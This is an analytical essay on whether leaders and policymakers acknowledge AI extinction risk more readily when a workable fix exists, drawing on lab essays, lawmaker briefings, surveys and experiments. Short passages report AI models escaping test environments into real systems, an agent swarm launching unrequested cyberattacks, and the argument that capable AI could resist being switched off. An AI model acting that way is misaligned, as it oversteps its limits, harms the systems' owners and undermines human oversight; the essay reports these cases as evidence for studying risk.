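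He may have found the hopeless version too unpleasant to accept, but he also gave reasons for rejecting it. He argued that people who predict inevitable disaster mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. They assume that an AI model will relentlessly pursue a single goal, but the models his researchers study are more complicated and behave in many different ways. He still thought that some of this behavior could be extremely dangerous. Someone with no wish to be comforted could make the same argument, because it is about evidence.

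In June, Amodei used *Policy on the AI Exponential* to call for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and government power to block unsafe ones. Anthropic had previously supported weaker rules, mainly requirements that companies disclose their safety procedures. He wrote that such measures weren't enough but "have felt like all that was possible", because policymakers had been hard to convince and nobody had known exactly what form the risks would take.

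By September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models, with help from governments.
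- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He said he hadn't supported the pause people proposed in 2023 because he thought it "made little sense" when researchers would have had no good use for the extra time. Models were then too weak to seriously deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, and he now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

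Amodei asked for stronger measures as he came to think they would work. He had already called the danger serious in January, eight months before he proposed the slowdown, so the essays are better evidence about what leads a leader to ask for action than about what leads him to admit a risk. In the research on fear appeals, too, trusting a remedy made people more likely to act, whether or not their beliefs changed.

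Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, supported him the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. But the plan can't have first led them to acknowledge the danger. In a 2015 blog post, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In July he told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the July statement, wrote in her comment on it that Hassabis had already publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

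### What else changed in 2026

The plan's contribution is also hard to judge because so much else happened that year. The events in the right-hand column come mainly from Nolan, PBS and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* in The Next Web.

| 2026 | What AI leaders and staff said | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| January | Amodei warns against "doomerism" but calls the risk serious | |
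| February | | Anthropic drops a safety commitment that it had made alone |
| April | | A version of Anthropic's Mythos model escapes a controlled test environment |
| June | Amodei asks for binding safety tests | The White House forces two Anthropic models offline; Anthropic files confidentially to sell shares to the public |
| Summer | Staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* | OpenAI and Anthropic announce that their models broke out of tests and got into real computer systems |
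| September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supports slowing down; Amodei publishes his plan | Coxon resigns two days after Pachocki's post and four days before Amodei's essay |

Amodei said two developments had convinced him. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

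Those are good reasons to become more worried, whether or not a fix is available. The incidents may also have made a fix look more achievable by making rival companies more willing to cooperate, as Coxon argued. If so, they changed both the evidence for the danger and the prospects for a fix, and the effects of these two changes would be nearly impossible to separate.

Publicity may also have prompted executives to speak. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people within days, and executives who stayed silent would have faced awkward questions. But before Coxon resigned, at least one senior leader, Pachocki, had already written that racing to build self-improving AI was risky and had supported both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules.

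### When an easy fix takes the place of denial

Someone who believes in an easy fix has no need to deny the danger. Suppose a researcher accepts that an advanced model would have a 20% chance of causing a serious accident if nobody intervened, but thinks engineers would switch it off in time in 95% of those cases. She would then put the overall risk at 20% × 5% = 1%, and a colleague who dismisses the evidence might give the same figure. If engineers would actually succeed in only half of those cases, the true risk is 10%, and both estimates are too low by the same amount.

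Executives may also find it more comfortable to trust the off switch than to deny that models misbehave, because they can then admit every incident and still feel safe, rather than having to explain each one away.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts about this fix. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. One of the nine statements they rated was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35% agreed with it.

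Experts who knew less about safety research were more likely to agree that people can always turn an AI off. Field asked whether they were familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the idea fairly well, 15% agreed with the statement, compared with 41% of the rest. He suggests that some experts doubt the danger because they haven't come across the research, rather than because they have read it and disagree. One argument they may have missed is that a capable AI system given almost any goal could resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

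The gap between 15% and 41% may be less meaningful than it looks. By Field's figures, about 26 people knew the idea well, so the 15% is only four people. Safety researchers are likely to know the idea and strongly disagreed with the statement, and many presumably chose their jobs because they were already worried. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers and none of those ten agreed, then four of the other 16 did, or 25%. In a sample this small, chance could easily produce a gap between 25% and 41%.

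Experts who wanted to build AI that outperforms the best human scientists "soon" also agreed more that people can always turn it off. Their agreement averaged about 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted to build it. This could be motivated reasoning, with enthusiasts persuading themselves that a simple fix exists. But people who sincerely think AI is easy to switch off have good reason to want it sooner.

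Field also tested whether reading about the danger changed participants' views. He randomly assigned each participant one of four texts: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about technological dangers, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants then rated the statements again. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes weren't statistically significant, and Aschenbrenner's scenario had about the same effect as the magazine article.

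Field takes this as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews and may be defensive about them. That is possible, but only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Experts may also have heard the arguments before. The response rate was low, and people who already cared about AI safety were probably more likely to answer. Few participants worked in industry, so the survey is weak evidence about executives.

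Executives seem to rely more on AI itself than on an off switch to make AI safe. Nolan reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better, and that both companies hope such models will find ways to make later ones safe. This hope can reassure executives as an off switch would.

### Money and publicity

AI companies have a financial reason to play down the danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", which he called a trap because that much money makes it very hard to accept any restraint. Critics say instead that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals.

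Money could push executives to acknowledge risks or to deny them, so it explains little unless we look at particular people. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Coxon told Axios he had left two months before his shares would have vested. He therefore had no further stake in Anthropic's valuation. Hubinger still worked there, but his admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is hard to explain as publicity for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Amodei's September essay is easier to explain that way because it presents Anthropic as the company that acts responsibly first, though it could also be sincere.

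Nolan notes that both companies would legally have to describe their risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the documents they give investors before a share sale. An executive might acknowledge a risk there because her lawyers insist, whatever she believes and whether or not anyone has a fix.

Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. We have only his word for how common this is. If he is right, a mild public statement is poor evidence that an executive doesn't believe in the danger.

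### Who joins and who leaves

Anthropic's staff may be worried about AI because the company hires people who already were. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman point out in *'Gambling with our lives'* that former OpenAI employees who were concerned about safety founded the company. Suppose 20 of every 100 AI researchers think extinction is a serious risk, and that they are four times as likely as the others to join a company known for safety. Half of that company's researchers will then be worried, even though nobody has changed their mind. If this is how Anthropic came to have worried staff, its many warnings would be weak evidence of how people in general respond to a danger without a fix.

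Hiring could also explain why senior staff are more worried. People who joined when the company was small probably chose it for its mission, while later recruits may have come for the pay or the interesting work. Alternatively, senior staff may worry more because they see the strongest models first. Marks's remark is consistent with both explanations, and he gave no figures.

Resignations may also affect which views are common among lab staff. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated resignations or mass statements from frontier labs since 2023. If researchers tend to resign once they conclude that the danger is serious and their company can't fix it, those who stay will mostly either doubt the danger or believe in a fix. A survey of the remaining staff would then find that people who worry about the danger also tend to believe in a fix, and readers might wrongly conclude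 that this belief had made them willing to worry. To avoid this mistake, a study would have to survey the same people over several years, including those who leave.

### Believing in the danger and building anyway

Marks gives two reasons why developers would keep building AI that they think could kill everyone: commercial incentives, and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise build it first. He adds that many staff "desperately want to slow down". On this account, they acknowledge the danger but can't fix it alone. Bénabou's model of groupthink suggests that people in this position will tend to deny the danger together. Marks's description of the labs therefore counts against the model, at least for the companies whose staff have spoken out.

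Motivated reasoning may still influence a different belief, that rival companies are less responsible. Staff at several companies can't all be right about this, but the belief is convenient because it lets them fully accept the risk and continue with interesting, well-paid work. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were convinced that nobody else would act responsibly. He thought it took extraordinary confidence to rule out any better path than racing to solve alignment in time. He didn't offer evidence that this confidence was misplaced, and one company might be more careful than the rest.

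By contrast, he said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. Some may be avoiding an unpleasant thought, while others may treat their work as a job and, like most people, rarely think about where it leads. Nobody has published a survey that could be used to distinguish these groups.

### Executives who reject the risk

The best-known sceptic among technology executives is Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the main supplier of the chips that AI companies use. In September 2026 he said there was a 0% chance that AI would end the world by 2030. He told CBS News that such predictions are irresponsible and not based on science (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). He has also said that the fears distract people (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*) and that the predictions "are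 hurtful" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) takes its title from his comment about the AI leaders who make these predictions.

His point about science is partly right, because Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, not a measurement. Some serious researchers think the chance is close to zero because they don't expect the leap in capability that the warnings depend on. But a lack of data doesn't justify a figure of exactly zero either. Concern also isn't limited to people who own shares in AI companies. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The claim that the predictions are hurtful or distracting is a reason not to make them publicly, and someone could accept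 it and still believe them.

Huang's position also fits solution aversion. A slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, and he would rather rely on existing laws than add new AI regulation (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). In August he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). His blunter statement came about a week after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, when the fix he opposed had become more likely. But the two statements are compatible, since he might think both that a careless lab should slow down and that no lab will end the world by 2030. September's warnings were also more extreme, so he had more to disagree with.

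*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) describes Nvidia's work to prevent further security breaches by AI agents. Huang's company is tackling a danger that it can help fix, while he rejects one whose proposed fix could reduce its sales. This is what the hypothesis predicts, but we would also expect it from someone who judges risks by what has already happened, because agents have broken into real systems and AI has not come close to ending the world.

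Huang and Hubinger may disagree less than the headlines suggest. Huang's 0% covers the years to 2030, while Hubinger's figure covers a decade, so someone who expects the danger to come after 2030 could nearly accept both. An interviewer could learn more by asking each for two probabilities over the same ten years, one assuming no further safeguards and one assuming the safeguards they expect. If Huang's first figure were high and his second low, he would be disagreeing with Hubinger mostly about the fixes.

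## Do policymakers set aside AI risks that come without a workable policy?

A government minister can agree with Hubinger that AI might kill everyone and still do nothing about it. Suppose he reads the safety team's no-fix memo and believes the 20% estimate, but has no rule to enforce, no budget for the purpose and no bill to put before parliament. He files the memo and goes back to working on hospital waiting times. Political scientists have studied this kind of behaviour for decades, and their best-known explanations don't require him to doubt the danger.

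### Why a government can ignore a danger it believes in

In *Speaking Truth to Power* (1979), Aaron Wildavsky argued that a difficulty counts as a problem only when somebody can do something about it. He wanted policy analysts to turn hopeless difficulties into smaller problems that some organisation could solve. If a minister says that losing control of AI "isn't a problem for my department", he may be using the word in Wildavsky's sense. He would then be describing what his department can do, and could still put the risk at 20%.

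John Kingdon gave a fuller account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power takes an interest. The political stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the public mood. A proposal has its best chance when someone connects all three during a short opening, which Kingdon called a policy window.

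Kingdon also distinguished the subjects officials are paying attention to from the shorter list they are about to decide on. A frightening event may be enough to get their attention, but a decision usually requires a proposal that looks workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on it. So the lack of a fix should hold up decisions about AI more than it reduces attention to AI, and it need not change anyone's beliefs.

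A member of parliament who wants to do the most good with her time would behave in the same way. Suppose she has room for one more issue and counts a serious AI accident as a loss of a million units. Giving a speech about it would lower the chance of an accident by perhaps one in ten million, which is worth 0.1 units to her. Saving a local bus route would be worth 50, so she works on that. If somebody then hands her a bill that, with her help, would lower the chance by one in ten thousand, working on it is worth 100, so she switches to AI even though her estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

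Setting a danger aside can do harm even when it starts as a sensible use of an official's time. If officials won't discuss a risk until it has a policy, nobody may fund the work of designing one. An official may also come to underrate a danger he has never had to study, like the inattentive executive described earlier. It would then be hard to distinguish him from someone who doesn't believe the danger is real.

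*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, describes a less orderly process. It concerns organisations such as universities, whose members disagree about goals, don't fully understand how the organisation works, and drift in and out of meetings. Problems and solutions pile up together like rubbish in a bin, and which solution gets matched to which problem depends a lot on timing. People with a favourite solution look for a problem it might solve. In the paper's computer simulations, organisations often made decisions that solved nothing, because they chose before anyone had raised the problem or after it had become attached to another decision.

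Kingdon found a similar pattern in Washington, where supporters of federal money for city buses and trains presented it first as a cure for traffic jams, then for air pollution, and then as a way to save energy.

The garbage can model complicates the idea that a fix makes people readier to admit a danger, because in that model people who already support a fix look for a danger to justify it. A politician who has wanted to break up large technology companies for years might start warning about AI because the warning helps his case. An observer would see a fix followed by an acknowledgement, as the hypothesis predicts, even though dread played no part. One way to tell the two explanations apart would be to ask him whether the danger would still worry him if his fix turned out not to reduce it.

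### Briefing British lawmakers

The most detailed account of how policymakers respond to warnings about AI comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, describes her meetings between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 with members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three of the lawmakers she briefed went on to publicly back a campaign statement on the risk of extinction, although people in Parliament had told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

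She later doubled the number of meetings. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff, and more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the statement, according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what use it was to go home "very aware" without knowing which steps to take. She thought this was a fair complaint. Lawmakers are used to problems such as poor bus service, where they know whom to call, but no single lawmaker can steer AI development. She has since tried to bring up practical next steps earlier in the conversation, so that the subject doesn't seem discouraging or irrelevant.

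Neither that parliamentarian nor those who gave what García Martínez calls defeatist replies disputed the danger. The defeatist replies were that governments hadn't even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet, so how could anyone manage something as powerful as AI? In fear-appeal terms, these policymakers doubted that any remedy would work. García Martínez answered that this is a reason to act before companies release the technology, since nobody can uninvent it afterwards.

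Others did doubt the danger, but for different reasons. One parliamentarian said that if a company were building something unacceptably risky, its board would stop it, which resembles trusting engineers to switch off a dangerous model. A staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Some suspected that chief executives were talking up AI to attract investment.

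In these anecdotes, the people who complained that there was no remedy seem to have accepted the danger, and those who doubted the danger didn't mention remedies. This fits Wildavsky's and Kingdon's accounts better than an explanation based on denial. But the evidence is weak, because people talking themselves out of a frightening belief would also give respectable reasons, such as doubts about the chief executives' motives. García Martínez also says that parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that her argument is stupid.

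Inexperience probably explains much of this too. She estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 knew AI mostly from occasionally using a chatbot. Many told her they wanted to learn more but had no time. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems.

In March 2026 the campaign found an opening of the kind Kingdon described. The government already had a cyber security bill before Parliament, and a group of MPs proposed an amendment to it. Alex Sobel, a Labour supporter of the campaign, had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, according to an assessment of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The House of Commons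 had not yet considered the amendment in early May.

### What the briefings can't tell us

One in three lawmakers briefed by May 2025 had signed. By May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, the share had risen to about 48.5%, according to lgonza, who excludes lawmakers who were already supporters when they met the campaign. If both figures are right, roughly 60% of the later meetings must have led to a signature, unless some of the first group signed months afterwards.

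The effect of the clearer next steps that García Martínez began to offer is hard to isolate, because a lot else changed in the same period. She reports that securing the first few supporters was the hardest part, because signing seemed riskier when few colleagues had done it. Once there were 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing her to others, and by then constituents were sending their MPs more emails about AI. She also mentions the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress. To find out whether the next steps made a difference, the campaign would have needed a comparison group of similar lawmakers who heard the same warning without them.

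ControlAI is also reporting on itself. The assessment by lgonza is not independent either, because its co-authors belong to a group that, as they disclose, collaborates with ControlAI and let ControlAI comment on a draft. They compare the campaign with eight others in Britain, including Zero Hour, a climate campaign that took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians, while ControlAI gained 125 in sixteen months. The comparison is good evidence that ControlAI collected signatures quickly, but it doesn't measure what the signatories believed.

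The statement makes this harder to find out because it combines a risk with a remedy. It first notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It then says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ends with a call for the UK to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A lawmaker who believes in the danger but opposes regulation can't sign it, while one who mainly wants to regulate deepfakes might.

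Suppose 60 of 100 lawmakers think the danger is real, and 33 of those 60 also want binding regulation. If only those 33 sign, the campaign gets support from about one in three lawmakers. If it instead proposed a remedy that 50 of the 60 liked, it would get 50 signatures. The 17 additional signers would already have believed the danger was real, but an observer might conclude that the better remedy had persuaded them.

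ControlAI's campaign suggests that a demanding remedy need not drive supporters away. The group first asked for regulation and only later focused on its real aim, a ban on developing superintelligence for the foreseeable future. According to García Martínez, MPs were calling for such a ban in debates and newspaper articles by December 2025. However, those who disliked the idea may have kept quiet.

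### What American local officials thought in 2022 and 2023

Surveys can reach officials who never agreed to a briefing. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports on surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The answers are dated because they came before AI agents broke into real computer systems and before the leading companies asked for a slowdown. They are still useful because the officials answered separate questions about dangers and policies.

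Most of the officials were worried about AI. Over the two years, 83% expected it to increase surveillance by 2050, 69% expected more misinformation and 53% expected it to weaken American democracy. But 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half did not feel informed enough to make them. These officials took the risks seriously but did not expect to do much about them, as Kingdon's account would predict for people with little power over the technology and few proposals to consider.

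Between the two surveys, the share who expected AI's overall effect to be negative by the end of the century rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. ChatGPT is the most likely reason for both increases, although Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other events.

The survey is also relevant to solution aversion. Fewer Republicans than Democrats favored regulation in both years (43% against 75% in 2022, and 68% against 84% in 2023), but the parties had similar expectations about most of AI's effects and differed less on these than on policy. If disliking regulation had led Republicans to deny the risks, they should also have been much less worried than Democrats. Perhaps AI was not yet a party issue in 2023, so admitting a risk didn't commit anyone to a side. Also, unlike participants in the climate experiments, the officials didn't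 read a proposed remedy alongside each question about effects.

Their answers about jobs show a similar pattern. Nearly half expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their area, while 58% rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone often proposed as a response to automation. They could accept the problem and reject that solution partly because 76% favoured another one, retraining workers. However, each official saw only some of the questions, and many who opposed the payments may not have expected job losses.

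### Was it solution aversion or distrust?

By September 2026 the American government had a policy proposal to consider, since Amodei had published his plan for pacing and rival executives had supported it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, objected to both the alarm and the proposed rules. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying in an interview, "I think this is becoming a panic". At an event on 16 September he blamed advocacy campaigns and the media for spreading fear, and said no new regulation was needed. Rozen (2026), in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*, adds that Trump had called the executives' requests for regulation a "hoax" two days earlier.

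Sacks, a senior adviser, seems to show solution aversion, since he dislikes the rules and doubts the danger that would justify them. But his own explanation is that the companies raising the alarm would benefit from what they are asking for.

Trump's former AI czar objected to two things Anthropic and OpenAI wanted from the government, but not to slowing down itself. He told the companies they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. One of the things he objected to was an exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. He said they wanted it "so you can form a cartel". The other was an official approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. The administration called the exemption request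 "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

When Amodei set out more detailed proposals at the end of November, Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry has bent to its own advantage. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he argues that safety requirements are a fixed cost. If the required assessments and audits cost $20 million for each model, a lab with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half.

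A law could avoid this by covering only the most capable models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones people can download and strip of safeguards, so exempting small companies would leave some of the danger unaddressed.

Whether the rules would favour large companies is a separate question from whether the danger is real. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the antitrust request a ruse but still suggest how to organise safety talks. So we can learn little about Sacks's view of the danger from his complaint about regulatory capture, and more from his remark about a panic.

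That remark could follow from a reasonable inference that a warning is weaker evidence when the speaker would profit from it whether or not it were true, as in the earlier example of the scientist and the tax advocate. Sacks's own interests deserve the same scrutiny, since venture capitalists invest in the kind of start-up he says the rules would hurt.

If distrust of the companies is Sacks's real reason for discounting warnings, he should give more weight to those from people who gain nothing by them, such as Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares vested. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks instead suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". He was right to discount the warning if he had evidence of that. Otherwise, he had found a new objection where his usual one was weak, which is how Kunda describes motivated reasoning.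 One remark is weak evidence, though, and he could reasonably think that Coxon was sincere but mistaken.

Many voters did not share his distrust. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. In another poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. These results make it harder to explain the administration's position as an attempt to please voters.

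Sacks also had a fix he liked, saying that developers should be responsible for the safety of their products and liable for any harm. If an acceptable remedy were enough to make people admit a danger, he might have called the danger serious and liability the answer to it. One reason he didn't may be that liability suits moderate harms. A court can make a company pay after its AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, but it can't do anything after a disaster that kills everyone. Somebody who thinks liability is sufficient probably already believes the worst outcomes are very unlikely, so Sacks's view of the risk may have shaped his choice of remedy, rather than the reverse.

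### The White House accord

On 29 September, about two weeks after Trump's "hoax" remark, six companies signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions safeguards against AI entering systems it isn't supposed to, and a plan for a ten-person board to oversee safety.

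The administration had therefore obtained a fix without conceding that the danger was grave. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The companies didn't have to agree about the danger to sign. Anthropic signed, and so did Nvidia, whose chief executive had said there was zero chance of AI ending the world by 2030.

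People can support the same precaution for different reasons. Amodei might see the audits as a small step towards preventing a catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, spoke at the White House about building public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump may have wanted to calm voters before the November elections, or to head off stricter rules from Congress. Kingdon would probably say that public alarm had opened a window for new policy, and that of the available proposals, a voluntary accord best suited an administration opposed to regulation.

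There is little sign that the administration took the warnings more seriously once it had a fix it welcomed, as might be expected if such a fix makes a danger easier to acknowledge. In late October, Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, and Sacks's charge of regulatory capture came two months after the accord. But the officials involved may have become more worried without saying so, and nobody has published their private risk estimates.

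The accord may also have made binding rules less likely, if lawmakers concluded that the companies were already dealing with the problem. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, but by 2 December VandeHei and Allen had found no new laws and no real enforcement. Congress might have been just as slow without the accord, since Trump had opposed new federal rules before the companies signed it.

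## Has anyone tested whether offering a fix changes beliefs about AI risk?

Public statements and voluntary agreements are a poor guide to whether a fix changes what leaders believe, because so much else happens at the same time. An experiment could test this more reliably by giving all participants the same evidence of a danger from AI, varying only what they are told about the fix, and asking how likely they think the danger is.

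Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether offering a fix changes beliefs about AI risk. Many experiments have tested messages about AI risk, but most vary the danger described, the tone or the speaker, and several measure support for a policy or project rather than belief. They still show how far beliefs about AI tend to move and what a proper test would have to avoid.

### Warnings that mention efforts to reduce the risk

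*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, comes closest to testing this ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of three groups that each read an article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing fast and could cause a catastrophe if bad actors misused it or people lost control of it. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

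The fearful article raised people's ratings of the existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% called the risk extremely high, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. If a fix makes a danger easier to admit, we might have expected the mixed and hopeful articles to raise the ratings more than they did.

However, the questions seem to have measured how much risk people expected overall, after allowing for any future safety work. As Johanna describes them, the questions asked how high the risk was and how likely a catastrophe was within five or ten years, without telling people to assume that nobody would do anything more to prevent one. People who read about promising safety work may therefore have had a good reason to give lower figures. The articles also probably differed in how much they said about the danger,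 so the three groups didn't see the same evidence.

The one sign of resistance was that readers found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear. They may have been defending themselves against a frightening message, or they may just have distrusted an article that covered only the risks. Results were also mixed in the climate experiments, where gloomy endings made people more sceptical in one set of studies and more worried in another.

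All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Its readers were also more inclined to think regulation would work. The fearful article won the most support for a six-month pause in development. Johanna calls the study "highly imperfect" and warns that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

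### Hearing that there are no safeguards

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) compared a project that had safeguards with one that didn't, although the safeguards protected the AI, not people. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 825 American adults. They asked about subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel, including pleasure and pain.

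In the experiment, participants imagined that they worked at a technology company ten years in the future and had come to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. One group read nothing more, another read that the company had no safeguards or norms to make painful experiences less likely for the model, and a third read that it had both. Everyone then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

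| Average support | Nothing said about safeguards | No safeguards | Safeguards in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 0.52 | −0.60 | 0.54 |
| US public | 0.04 | −0.70 | 0.25 |

Learning that there were no safeguards lowered the AI researchers' support for the project by 1.12 points, or nearly a full standard deviation. Only 22% of that group supported it, compared with 54% of those told nothing about safeguards. Learning that safeguards existed made almost no difference, with 56% in support. The public showed a similar pattern, and its slightly higher support when told of safeguards could be due to chance.

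People who heard nothing therefore responded much as if the safeguards existed. Perhaps they assumed that any serious company would take basic precautions, or hadn't thought about the model suffering until the researchers mentioned it. Either way, an experiment that compared an easy fix only with silence might find no effect, even if people would react strongly to hearing that no fix exists. The test that still needs to be run should include both comparison groups, one told nothing and one told that no fix exists.

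The experiment can't show whether people deny a danger that has no fix. The researchers asked about support for the project and told participants what to believe about the model, so nobody could respond to the bad news by doubting it. Someone who takes the suffering seriously might also sensibly oppose a project that lacks safeguards. Opposing it was easy here because the project was imaginary and participants would lose nothing if it stopped. An executive who came to the same conclusion about her own company's model would have far more to lose.

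### Experiments that change the danger

In most experiments on AI messages, participants read nothing about a fix, or all read the same thing about it. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), each participant read one of 24 scenarios about a fictional AI tool, either with or without a description of something going wrong. Political scientists at the University of Zurich showed more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK headlines about catastrophe from AI, its present harms such as discrimination, or its benefits. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) described AI's effects on the environment to 2,142 Americans as either good or bad.

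In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of their 2,440 American participants that AI able to replace many human workers would arrive in 2026, and told others 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts had little effect on when people expected jobs to disappear or which policies they supported. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased their worry about losing their own jobs, perhaps because it seemed more believable. If a date two years away has so little effect, a sentence or two about a fix may also have little effect.

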